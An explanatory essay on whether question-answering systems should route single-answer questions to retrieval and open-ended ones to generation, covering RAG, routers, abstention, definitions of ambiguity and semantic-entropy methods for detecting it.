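# Routing questions between retrieval and generation by whether they have a single answer

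## Retrieval, generation and the rule for choosing between them

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. It can get the answer by lookup, that is, from a source outside the language model, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. Or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can generate the answer itself. For decades, most people used only a limited form of lookup, in which a search engine returned a ranked list of documents and the reader had to find the answer in them. In *From Matching to Generation*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) trace the move from those lists to generated answers, which they warn may be irrelevant, out of date or factually wrong.

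Many systems can now both retrieve and generate answers, so they need a way to choose between the two. One natural rule is to use retrieval for determinate questions and generation for open-ended ones. A determinate question has a single verifiable answer or a bounded set of them, while an open-ended question has many good answers that don't rule each other out. The rule depends on several assumptions about how search engines and language models behave, and those assumptions could turn out to be false.

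### What a language model stores

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters until it predicts the next piece of text well. The parameters come to encode facts in the process, because a sentence about France is easier to predict once they encode that Paris is its capital. After training, the parameters stay fixed. Closed-book generation means answering from them alone, with no search or other tools.

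A language model's capacity to memorise can be measured. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised until they reached capacity, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and only then began to generalise. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters holds roughly 450 megabytes. A date of birth within a known century takes only about 15 bits, but there are a great many dates of birth to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

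A model can also store a fact in its parameters and still fail to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts in its test, yet failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts when they answered directly. Such failures are hard to spot from the output, because a wrong date looks just like a right one.

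### Search, passages, answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model something to read before it writes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question a retriever picked out the few chunks that matched best, and a generator wrote an answer from them. The system scored a candidate answer *y* to a question *x* by adding up over the retrieved passages *z*:

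$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the retriever's weight for passage *z*, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the generator outputs *y* given that passage. Suppose passage A has a weight of 0.7 and passage B a weight of 0.3, and the generator outputs a certain date with probability 0.9 given A and 0.1 given B. The date scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A good passage can outweigh a poor one, but a wrong passage with a high weight will lead to a wrong answer.

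On Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google, the RAG system matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time. A closed-book model scored 34.5%, despite having 11 billion parameters to the RAG generator's 400 million. Even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the RAG system was right 11.8% of the time.

Current systems mostly drop the formula and paste the passages into the model's prompt, which Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe as the default. A plain account of the whole process comes from the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, who divide it into seven stages:

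1. Before any question arrives, cut the documents into chunks and index them, both by their exact words and by their meaning.
2. Turn the user's question into one or more search queries.
3. Pull in a wide pool of candidate chunks.
4. Reorder the pool with a slower, more accurate model.
5. Remove duplicates and pack the best passages, with their sources and dates, into the prompt.
6. Have the model write an answer from those passages, with a citation for each claim, or decline if the evidence is too thin.
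7. Show the sources to the reader and keep a log.

A search engine is an example of a tool, an external program that the model can call. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model outputs a structured request that names the tool and its inputs. Other code, on the developer's machine or on Anthropic's servers, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues writing or makes another request.

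### Routers and the MRKL design

Research on question answering began with short factual questions. BASEBALL, a program from 1961, answered queries about one season of games, and LUNAR did the same in the early 1970s for the chemistry of moon rocks. The first large-scale test with no fixed subject was held at TREC-8 in 1999. According to the *Overview* of that test published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the most accurate systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions. Simple word matching was enough when a response could run to 250 bytes, about a paragraph, but not when it was limited to 50. In the modular systems that appeared around 2022, a component called a router sent each input to a calculator, a database or a language model. Soon models began to make this choice themselves. As van Duijn and colleagues describe ReAct (2022),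 a model alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. With Self-RAG (2023), a model can pause mid-answer to request more documents. Tang and colleagues reserve the word "agentic" for systems like these, where the model controls the search as it goes instead of following steps a designer fixed in advance.

MRKL is the modular system that comes closest to the rule. Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) proposed it at AI21 Labs in *MRKL Systems* because the language models of the day had no access to current or private data and were poor at arithmetic. Its modules are language models, large or small, and symbolic programs such as a calculator, a currency converter or a link to a database. A router sends each input to the module that can best respond, and that module's output can go on to another one. If no module fits, the input goes to the general-purpose language model.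 This is not quite routing by determinacy, because the criterion is whether a suitable module exists, rather than whether the question has a single answer. Karpas and colleagues left the question of how the router should choose for a separate discussion.

A calculator needs numbers and an operation, so a system that uses one must first extract them from the user's sentence. To test this step, Karpas and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on single-digit additions and then tried it on sums of up to nine digits. With the calculator doing the arithmetic, accuracy was 100% at every length. GPT-3, a 2020 model working without a calculator, got all the two-digit sums right, 80.4% of the three-digit ones and 9.3% of the five-digit ones. But when the training questions used digits and the test questions spelled the numbers out, the calculator system's accuracy dropped to 15.6%. All of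 those errors came from extracting the calculator's input. Database lookups can fail in the same way, because even an error-free register is no help if the query names the wrong person.

Some routers follow hand-written rules, and others learn the choice from examples. Both kinds choose before they have any evidence. Tang and colleagues point out that a bad choice still returns an answer, though a weaker one, and that detecting the mistake would require running the other path as well.

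A system can also abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer, by saying "I don't know" or by asking what the user meant. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, treats it as a spectrum. A model can refuse outright, or it can abstain partially by saying that it cannot answer and then offering a guess. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how one scores an "I don't know" against a wrong answer.

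### A birthday and a hedge

Suppose someone asks for the date of birth of a minor official, such as the person who ran a small port's harbour office in the 1950s. The question has one answer, but the date may have appeared only once in the model's training text, or never. Without retrieval, the model may well give a full date anyway.

The lookup path resembles an example in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search feature. To answer a question about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, the model searches for "claude shannon birth date", retrieves Shannon's Wikipedia page, and writes that he was born on April 30, 1916. It attaches the page's address and the words that support the claim. This is a grounded answer, meaning that the cited source supports its claims. The steps are the same for the harbour official, but the web has less information about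 them. The search may return an obituary, a page about someone with the same name, or nothing. If it returns nothing, the system should abstain.

The question of how to settle a dispute with a neighbour has more than one good answer. One might suggest a calm conversation and another mediation. A model writing closed-book has plenty of text about quarrels to draw on. A search might turn up the British government's page *How to resolve neighbour disputes*, which sets out six steps: talk to the neighbour, contact the landlord if the neighbour is a tenant, try mediation, complain to the council about a nuisance such as barking dogs, call the police over violence or harassment, and go to court as a last resort. A model could have written most of that without the search, so the rule looks right so far.

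But suppose the quarrel is over a hedge. The government's guide *High hedges*, last updated in 2017, contains details that general good sense would not supply. The hedge must be more than 2 metres tall, consist of at least two trees or shrubs in a line, and be mostly evergreen or semi-evergreen. The council will most likely charge a fee for handling the complaint, and does not usually refund it even if the complaint succeeds. It cannot order the neighbour to remove the hedge or to trim it below 2 metres. A neighbour who ignores the council's order faces a fine of up to £1,000. An open-ended question can therefore contain determinate facts like these, and a closed-book answer that got one of them wrong could cost the reader money.

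### The rule as an argument

To get from these examples to a general policy, the rule needs four premises:

1. A system can tell, when a question arrives, whether it has one answer.
2. Lookup answers such questions more reliably than the model does alone.
3. Open-ended questions lose little without lookup.
4. Where neither path serves, the system can abstain.

It also assumes that lookup is worth avoiding when it adds nothing; otherwise one would look everything up. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of processing the retrieved text. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, so the search fee is a few cents at most, while comparative research can take ten or more searches. Van Duijn and colleagues add that retrieving every time can reduce accuracy as well as efficiency.

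Premise 1 would be false if even careful readers could not tell from a question's wording whether it has one answer, and so sorted the same questions differently. The rule might then be sound in principle, but no system could apply it. In the 1999 NIST test, Voorhees and Tice (2000) had several people judge the same responses and found that they legitimately disagreed about which were correct, even for short questions of fact. The judges disagreed about answers, not about kinds of question, so this finding does not refute the premise, but it suggests that "one answer" is a looser property than it sounds.

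The case for looking up determinate questions would fail if models alone did as well on some large, identifiable class of them, or if searches returned enough misleading pages to cancel the gain. Lewis and colleagues measured a ten-point lead for retrieval, which supports the premise, but that was in 2020. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, letting the leading models reason before answering cut their recall failures to 11 or 12% of the facts. The premise may well hold for questions about the harbour official and fail for questions about Claude Shannon. Anthropic already uses a different rule, based on freshness. Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly on established facts and mathematics, so the model answers a great many determinate questions without searching.

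The rule would be undermined for open-ended questions if answers written with retrieval were clearly more accurate or more useful than answers written without it. Lewis and colleagues found some evidence of this too. They had models write clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a task with many good answers, and asked people to compare 452 pairs. The judges found the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of the pairs, and the clue written without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. The models were small by present standards, and a quiz clue contains far more facts for its length than advice about neighbours, so the result may carry over only in some cases.

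Premise 4 fails if systems answer when they should decline. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark for abstention, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, fail on unanswerable questions. Its test is not especially strict, since admitting ignorance, expressing high uncertainty or pointing out a flaw in the question counts as abstaining. If systems in use share this failing, someone who asks for the harbour official's birthday will get a date whether or not anyone ever recorded it.

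## What makes a question's answer determinate

It helps to know whether people can agree on which questions have one answer before asking whether software can spot them. Counting correct answers does not identify these questions. "Where is the Colosseum?" has at least three correct answers (Rome, Italy and Europe), yet it is a simple question of fact. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has only two, Tbilisi and Atlanta, but they are on different continents and the asker wants only one of them.

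Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, use both questions to argue that what matters is whether the answers conflict. By their definition, a question is ambiguous if it has two valid answers that cannot both hold under a single interpretation. No one place called Georgia has both Tbilisi and Atlanta as its capital. The Colosseum is in Rome, Italy and Europe all at once. From this test they derive four classes:

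- **Surface-detectable ambiguous:** the question is broken or unfinished, such as "where is the" or "who sings this".
- **Knowledge-dependent ambiguous:** the question is well formed, but someone has to know about both Georgias to see the problem.
- **Closed unambiguous:** the answers converge on one fact or a bounded set of facts, as with "Who directed The Godfather?"
- **Open unambiguous:** there is one reading and many compatible answers, as with "How should I organize my desk?"

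Let $V_r(q)$ be the set of valid answers to question $q$ under reading $r$, where answers that state the same fact count as one. A question is determinate (closed and unambiguous) if it has one reasonable reading and $V_r(q)$ is bounded. It is open-ended (open and unambiguous) if it has one reading and $V_r(q)$ is unbounded but free of conflict. It is ambiguous if some answer in $V_r(q)$ conflicts with an answer in $V_s(q)$, where $s$ is another reading. If two readings lead to the same answers, a system can reply without asking which one the user meant.

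Whether a question has a single answer depends largely on which answers count as the same. Lee and colleagues merge two answers if a single response could contain both without making either one incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. This rule merges items on a list, such as the filming locations of a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. It also merges a peak, a state and a country as the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, and a band and its vocalist as the answer to who sings a song.

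Lee and colleagues used these rules to relabel questions from AmbigNQ, an earlier collection that marks which questions are ambiguous. They took 2,000 questions, dropped 321 whose answers change over time, and changed the labels of about 13% of the remaining 1,679, moving 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. When two of them labelled 150 queries independently, they agreed on 88%, a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But 50 of the 150 were broken queries such as "where is the", which are easy to spot and probably inflate the agreement.

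### Other ways of drawing the line

Yang and Zhao (2024), in *Are LLMs Aware that Some Questions are not Open-ended?*, used a scale instead of classes. They wanted a model to choose its words more predictably where a question leaves little freedom, so two people scored each of 3,500 questions by how deterministic the answer should be:

| Points | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| 4 | One unique answer, including calculations and factual knowledge |
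| 3 | Logical reasoning, writing or changing code, rewriting, summarising, translating, reading comprehension |
| 2 | Discussions of code, and creative questions that call for some expertise |
| 1 | Creative and open-ended questions, such as "What do you think about...?" |

The scale may suit that purpose, but it would make a poor router. A sum and a date of birth both get 4 points, though the sum requires a calculator and the date of birth requires a register. A translation gets 3, and it usually requires little lookup because the text is already in the request. Averaging the two scores also hides disagreement, since a question scored 4 and 2 gets the same average as one that both people scored 3.

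Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, classified queries by what answering them requires. A single verifiable source can settle a factoid query, while an analytical query needs reasoning beyond retrieval, as with requests for instructions, comparisons, predictions and advice. They labelled about 3,000 queries by hand, trained classifiers on them, and ran the classifiers over more than 1.8 million prompts from real chatbot users. About 40% of the prompts were requests for information, and 60% of those were analytical. The hand-labelled set, which they drew mainly from sensitive subjects such as health and money, had 1,915 analytical queries and 1,162 factoid ones.

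The 60% of these queries classed as analytical are not necessarily open-ended. "How do I configure X?" counts as analytical even if the manual allows only one procedure, and so does a prediction, although only one outcome will occur. A long calculation fits both the factoid and the analytical definitions, since it ends in a single verifiable fact but takes several steps. The published examples don't fully follow the guidelines. "How do I calculate the VAT of a shopping list in the Philippines?" asks for a procedure but is listed as a factoid query. After training on the guidelines, three annotators reached a multi-rater kappa of only 0.62 on 990 queries.

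In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked the simpler question of whether a query could reasonably have several different, similarly valid answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort real chatbot queries, and it classified 26,070 (about 75%) as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. The open-ended share is higher than 60% partly because Jiang and colleagues kept requests for poems, essays and jokes, which Ceron and colleagues counted separately from information-seeking.

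To check the labels, Jiang and colleagues took 100 queries from their open-ended collection, Infinity-Chat, and had three people judge each one. A majority called 89% of the queries open-ended, and at least one person called each query open-ended. GPT-4o had already labelled all 100 as open-ended, so the check suggests that few closed questions were mislabelled as open-ended, but it did not measure how many open-ended questions were mislabelled as closed. The judges also disagreed about how many reasonable answers a query had. They chose fewer than 3 in 19% of their ratings and more than 20 in 35%. For one query, the three people chose "fewer than 3", "10 to 20" and "more than 20".

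Whether a question has many answers is separate from whether those answers can be checked. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction by placing eight types of task along a spectrum of verifiability. Naming one Spanish-speaking country has many correct answers, and an atlas can confirm each of them. A riddle also has many good answers, but there is no reference to check them against. "Why is Isaac Newton famous?" falls in between, because credible references can confirm parts of an answer but can't settle which parts to include. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) divides multi-answer questions similarly. It compares answers with a reference list where the set of answers is fixed, and otherwise uses a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a response.

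For routing, whether an answer can be checked seems more useful than whether it is the only correct one. Retrieval helps when a source can confirm or refute an answer, no matter how many other answers would also be correct.

A question's wording also affects how many answers it has. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how diverse models' responses are, needed prompts with many possible answers. Its instructions for writing them include an openness check that several clearly different answers are plausible. They also forbid extra qualifiers, because any qualifier narrows the range of answers. Adding "that won Best Picture in 1973" to "Name a film" reduces the possible answers from any film to one.

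### Difficulty, knowledge, sources and time

A determinate question can be very hard. Jain and colleagues give the example "How many divisors does 196 have?" Since 196 = 2² × 7², the answer is (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 9. With a 500-digit number, the question might be too hard to answer in practice, but it would still have exactly one answer. An easy question can also be open-ended, such as how to organise a desk.

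The divisor question also shows that an answer can be determinate without being written down anywhere. It follows from the question alone, so the right tool is a few lines of code rather than a search engine.

A question can also be determinate without having a known answer. "Is there life on other planets?" has a yes-or-no answer, but Jiang and colleagues list it as open-ended. Their choice is defensible because nobody knows the answer, so a useful response has to survey the evidence, and there are many good ways to do that. But the label then depends on what people can say at present. If a probe found microbes on Mars, the same question would call for a lookup.

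The harbour official's birthday is a similar case, since the date exists even if no record of it does. Under Ceron and colleagues' guidelines, a factoid query seeks information traceable to authoritative sources, so this query might become factoid if an archivist found the register. Ideally, a router would take into account whether a source exists, but often the only way to find out is to search.

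Answers can also change over time. Lee and colleagues dropped 321 questions, 16% of their sample, for this reason. They kept 28 others whose answers should hold for some years, such as which country is the most populous (India). They also left out questions that depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?" Excluding such questions makes sense for a dataset that needs stable labels. But questions with changing answers are among those that most need a lookup, and a router trained on the remaining questions would get few examples of them.

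Questions about the user are common in some settings. Mueller and Minsky (2018), in *Using Thought-Provoking Children's Questions to Drive Artificial Intelligence Research*, classified 244 questions from the children's magazine *Highlights* and found that 54 had exactly one answer, 49 had several, 59 had many, and 46 depended on personal experience. "How many teeth do you have?" is fully determinate, but no search engine will find the answer. The definition should therefore specify that a determinate question has one answer, or a bounded set of answers, for a given asker at a given time.

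### When several answers are right

"Name three cities in Europe" is a clear request, but there are 161,700 ways to choose three cities from a list of just 100. The question is probably closed under Lee and colleagues' definition, because the set of valid answers is finite, though a person might well call it open-ended. Mueller and Minsky faced the same difficulty with "Name three animals that hatch from eggs". They put it in the class for questions with a few short answers, which fits if "birds" counts as one animal, but there are thousands of answers if each species counts separately.

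The usual way to mark such answers is to compare them with a single reference answer, and that fails here. If the reference is "Paris, Rome and Madrid", then "Oslo, Vienna and Prague" matches none of it and is perfectly correct. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, replace right and wrong with eight classes. The first three share the top rank:

1. **Exact:** it repeats the reference.
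2. **Equivalent:** it gives the same content in other words.
3. **Alternative-correct:** it names three different European cities.
4. **Overinclusive-valid:** it adds something true, such as where each city is.
5. **Partial:** it names only two.
6. **Overinclusive-invalid:** it adds something false, such as a city outside Europe.
7. **Invalid:** it is wrong in some other way.
8. **Contradictory:** it contradicts the reference or the question's premise.

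They also built an automatic score to reproduce this ranking. It first turns the reference and the candidate answer into full statements, $g$ and $p$. A classifier then estimates the probability that one statement entails the other, that it is neutral towards it, or that it contradicts it. The score in each direction is

$$D(a \to b) = P_{\text{entail}}(a \to b) + 0.3\, P_{\text{neutral}}(a \to b)$$

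and the total is $0.85\, D(g \to p) + 0.15\, D(p \to g)$.

Suppose a question asks where the Colosseum is, the reference is "Rome" and the answer is "Italy". Being in Rome entails being in Italy, so the classifier might give that direction 0.90 for entailment and 0.08 for neutral, which makes $D$ = 0.924. Being in Italy doesn't entail being in Rome, so the reverse direction might get 0.05 and 0.85, which makes $D$ = 0.305. The total is about 0.83, which seems fair for an answer that is true but vague.

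The formula does worse on the three cities. Neither "Paris, Rome and Madrid are in Europe" nor "Oslo, Vienna and Prague are in Europe" follows from the other. If the classifier labelled both directions fully neutral, a fully correct answer would score 0.3. The classes allow for alternative correct answers, but a score that compares statements with one reference cannot directly identify them.

Overall, Yotkova and colleagues found that their score ranked the better answer higher in 77.7% of pairs, against 61.1% for the best existing measure they tried. It was less accurate at telling true additions from false ones, ranking the answer with true additions higher only about 69% of the time. This weakness matters because a chatbot rarely replies with a bare date. A "verifiable" answer usually comes in a paragraph of other claims, which also need to be verified.

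### Questions that the rule would misroute

Either retrieval or generation can work for the capital of Georgia, since a search can find both capitals and a model will almost certainly have stored both. However, the system may pick one reading without mentioning the other. The simplest remedy is to label the answers as Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state, which reduces the ambiguous question to two facts. This won't work for "where is the", which has endless possible completions, so the system has to ask the user to clarify. The Colosseum is a problem only for a crude router that takes three different answers as a sign that the question is open-ended and skips the lookup.

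"What is the largest city?" is arguably worse than the Georgia question, though it looks safer. "Largest" may refer to population or land area, and a population count may stop at the city limits or include the suburbs. Even specialists can miss this kind of ambiguity. Jain and colleagues use "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" to illustrate a task with one verifiably correct answer, but the answer is Mexico by population and Argentina by area. The rule would send both questions to lookup, where the first page may give one name without stating which definition it uses, so a grounded answer could still be wrong for the person who asked.

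"How many eggs do tigers lay?" has the form of a determinate question, but it falsely assumes that tigers lay eggs. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) reports how models answered a similar question, whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. Bloom, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered that they were smaller. When asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly said that they don't. So the model had the relevant fact but didn't apply it.

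A question about tiger eggs falsely assumes that tigers lay eggs, and the right response is to correct that premise. Lookup could easily make matters worse, since a search may return pages about tiger salamanders, which do lay eggs. Yet under the eight classes of Yotkova and colleagues, an answer that contradicts the question's premise falls in the lowest class unless the reference answer's writer had already noticed the mistake. Other false premises are much harder to catch, such as when someone asks for the retirement date of a harbour official who died in the job.

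The question "Who will win the 2030 World Cup?" is determinate in one sense, because a single team will win, but there is no fact to retrieve yet. A search would return betting odds and pundits' forecasts, and the system might present one of them as the answer. A model without retrieval can only guess from older information. The best response is that nobody knows yet, perhaps followed by the current odds, which require a lookup. After the final, an ordinary search can answer the question.

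A conjecture that nobody has proved or disproved resembles the World Cup in that no source contains the answer. But lookup does well here, because "still unproved" is an accurate and useful reply, and a model's stored knowledge of what is unproved goes out of date. The conjecture also differs from the World Cup in an important way. A proof, if there is one, follows from the axioms, so a model that reasons well might find it without any source, and a proof-checking program could then verify it. In that case the rule would have sent a determinate question down the wrong path. (A few conjectures can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, and mathematicians disagree about whether those have a single answer at all.)

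Questions like "Is the death penalty wrong?" fit none of the four classes well. This one has a clear reading, so asking the user what they meant would help little. It isn't open-ended like a question about how to organise a desk, because "yes" and "no" are incompatible. If both count as valid answers, Lee and colleagues' definition makes the question ambiguous, which seems wrong. If only one is valid, the question is determinate, but no register or experiment will show which one. Mueller and Minsky had a separate class, "debatable", for questions whose answers are hard to judge correct, though their examples were less contentious, such as whether it is harder to ride a bike or to run fast.

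A router that relied on grammatical form would send a yes-or-no question about the death penalty to lookup, which might return one campaign group's position as fact. Generation is better if the model lays out the main arguments on each side. One response can include all of these arguments even though their conclusions conflict, so a yes-or-no question can still have an open-ended response.

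## Recognising from the wording whether a question has one answer

The rule's first premise is that a system can tell, when a question arrives, whether the question has one answer. Asking a language model the question several times and checking whether its answers agree is a poor way to tell, because the answers can differ even when the question has only one answer, and can agree when it has several.

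### Spread among sampled answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a set of answers differs in meaning. A system samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other, so "Tbilisi is the capital" and "The capital is Tbilisi" go together. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. For ten answers, the maximum is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, reached when all ten differ in meaning.

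Lee and colleagues published ten candidate answers each for the capital of Georgia, the Colosseum and the desk. Of the answers about the Colosseum, five name Rome (counting "central Rome" as Rome), three name Italy and two name Europe. The entropy is therefore

$$-(0.5 \log_2 0.5 + 0.3 \log_2 0.3 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2) \approx 1.49 \text{ bits}$$

The last row of the table adds an invented case, a model guessing at the harbour official's birthday.

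| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Entropy (bits) | Why the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Georgia | 5 Atlanta, 5 Tbilisi | 1.00 | The question has two readings |
| Location of the Colosseum | 5 Rome, 3 Italy, 2 Europe | 1.49 | One place, at three levels of detail |
| How to organise a desk | 10 different suggestions | 3.32 | There are many good answers |
| The official's birthday | 10 different dates | 3.32 | The model doesn't know |

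The Colosseum question is determinate and the Georgia question is ambiguous, yet the Colosseum has the higher entropy. For a router, the bottom two rows are the real problem. The rule sends the desk to generation and the birthday to lookup, and their scores are identical. (Lee and colleagues asked the model for every plausible answer, so ordinary sampling would probably produce less spread, but for the same mixture of reasons.)

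Researchers mostly use semantic entropy to predict errors, since a model that lacks the answer tends to produce varied guesses. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well this works on ambiguous questions, using five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and drawing ten answers to each question. High entropy went with a high error rate on unambiguous questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was much the same whether entropy was low or high. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that measures of this kind are guaranteed to track gaps in a model's knowledge only when the question itself contributes no uncertainty.

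Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of the number of levels in Pac-Man, for which both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising) are defensible answers. A predictor that used semantic entropy alone estimated a 73.8% chance of error. When they added a classifier that estimates ambiguity, the figure fell to 0.0%, and for the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one answer, it was 1.2%. But the classifier assigned the two questions similar probabilities of being ambiguous, 0.53 for Pac-Man and 0.44 for the sonnet.

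It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from recognising ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used AmbigQA, a collection of real Google queries with human labels for ambiguity, to score how well semantic entropy picks out the answers to reject, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 with the classifier's estimates, but only to 0.47 with the human labels. They suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the estimates may contain other information about errors, since the classifier computes them from the same uncertainty measures.

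Semantic entropy barely works as a direct test for ambiguity. Such tests are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen unambiguous one, so 0.5 is chance. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.54 on AmbigQA.

### Comparing readings instead of answers

Entropy computed over a model's answers can reflect what the model knows as well as what the question means. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) instead computes entropy over readings of the question, without having the model answer it. A model first lists the ways someone might mean the question. For "When did the series The Office end?", the list might include the US version and the UK version. A second call merges readings that differ only in phrasing, and a third can estimate how likely each one is.

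Averaged over three benchmarks, this method of comparing readings had an AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for the best method that compares answers. The gain came mostly from questions about pictures and requests for database queries. On AmbigQA the two approaches were nearly equal, at 0.670 and 0.667, but comparing readings used about 157 output tokens (pieces of words) per question instead of 400 to 650. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether a question was ambiguous took 27 tokens and gave an AUROC of 0.667, against 0.715 when the same model compared readings. None of these scores is high enough to trust the result for a single question.

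Nahum and colleagues also found direct evidence that a model's answers reflect gaps in its knowledge as well as the question's ambiguity. They kept the list of readings fixed and changed only the model that answered. On AmbigQA, replacing a larger model with a smaller one lowered the AUROC by up to 4.2 points, even though the questions were just as ambiguous.

Comparing readings can help a system decide whether to ask the user what they meant, but not whether to use lookup or generation. "Who directed The Godfather?" and "How should I organize my desk?" each have a single reading, so both should score near zero. Nahum and colleagues exclude clear questions with several valid answers from their analysis, and those are the questions the rule is meant to send to generation.

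### When the answers agree

Low spread among sampled answers doesn't show that a question has one answer, either. A model asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country might say Mexico ten times out of ten, giving zero entropy, even though Argentina is larger by area. Nahum and colleagues call this suppression. A model that can answer the question under one reading may reuse that answer for the others, which hides the ambiguity.

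Models also repeat plain mistakes. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found that even in the 5% of cases where a model's answers varied least, other models disagreed with it more when it was wrong than when it was right. They added disagreement between models to the variation in each model's own answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

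The measure works best when a question has a single correct answer that different models phrase alike. It works badly on tasks such as summarising, where two models can write different summaries that are both acceptable. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement on such tasks need not reflect uncertainty. This limitation is reasonable for a measure of error, but it makes using the measure for routing circular, because one must already know that a question has one answer to infer much from disagreement about it.

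### Certainty word by word

An older approach used a language model's next-word probabilities within a single answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word or word piece that could come next. The distribution is steep if one option has nearly all the probability and flat if many options are about equally likely. Yang and Zhao measured steepness with kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values are much larger than the rest, and averaged it over the whole answer. They expected steeper distributions for questions with limited answers than for open-ended ones.

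They tested Llama 2 and Falcon, two families of models from 2023. Both were somewhat more certain on common-sense questions and school mathematics than on requests for essays, discussion or advice, but hardly more certain on questions of factual knowledge, such as history and famous people. Larger models were more certain about everything, but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The measure may exaggerate this failure because it averages over every word, and the phrasing of a sentence about Napoleon can vary a good deal without changing the facts.

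Yang and Zhao then tried to supply the missing distinction by training a small separate network to predict their determinacy scores from the model's internal state as it reads the question. During generation, the prediction sets a target steepness, and the system adjusts the temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards likely words when lowered and towards unlikely words when raised. With the smallest Llama 2, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 56.3% on factual knowledge and from 21.0% to 29.8% on school mathematics. With the largest, factual accuracy rose from 66.1% to 68.5%, but mathematics fell from 62.7% to 61.5%. Llama 2's scores for open-ended writing changed by at most 0.12 points out of 10.

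These models are long out of date, so their indecision is little evidence of how current ones behave. But the results suggest that a model's internal state may hold information about the kind of question even when its answers don't show it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state detected ambiguity on AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. But on TriviaQA, the classifier did no better than entropy.

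### ARCHIVE: looking for contradictions

Since spread alone can't separate Georgia from the Colosseum, Lee and colleagues built a system that checks whether the answers contradict one another. It is called ARCHIVE, and it sorts queries into their four classes: broken or unfinished, ambiguous but well formed, closed (determinate) and open-ended. It works as follows:

1. **Early exit.** A small language model turns the query's wording into a list of numbers. A classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the query is broken, like "where is the". If the probability is above a threshold (0.26 on average), ARCHIVE labels the query and stops.
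2. **Ten candidate answers.** Otherwise, a larger model lists plausible answers as short statements. It does this five times, and ARCHIVE keeps the ten most frequent distinct ones, repeating some if there are fewer.
3. **A 10×10 grid.** For each ordered pair of answers, another model estimates the probability that the first entails the second, is neutral towards it or contradicts it.
4. **Adjustment.** A small network rescales those three probabilities according to the wording of the question.
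5. **Classification.** A last network reads the grid and the wording together, and labels the query ambiguous, closed or open-ended.

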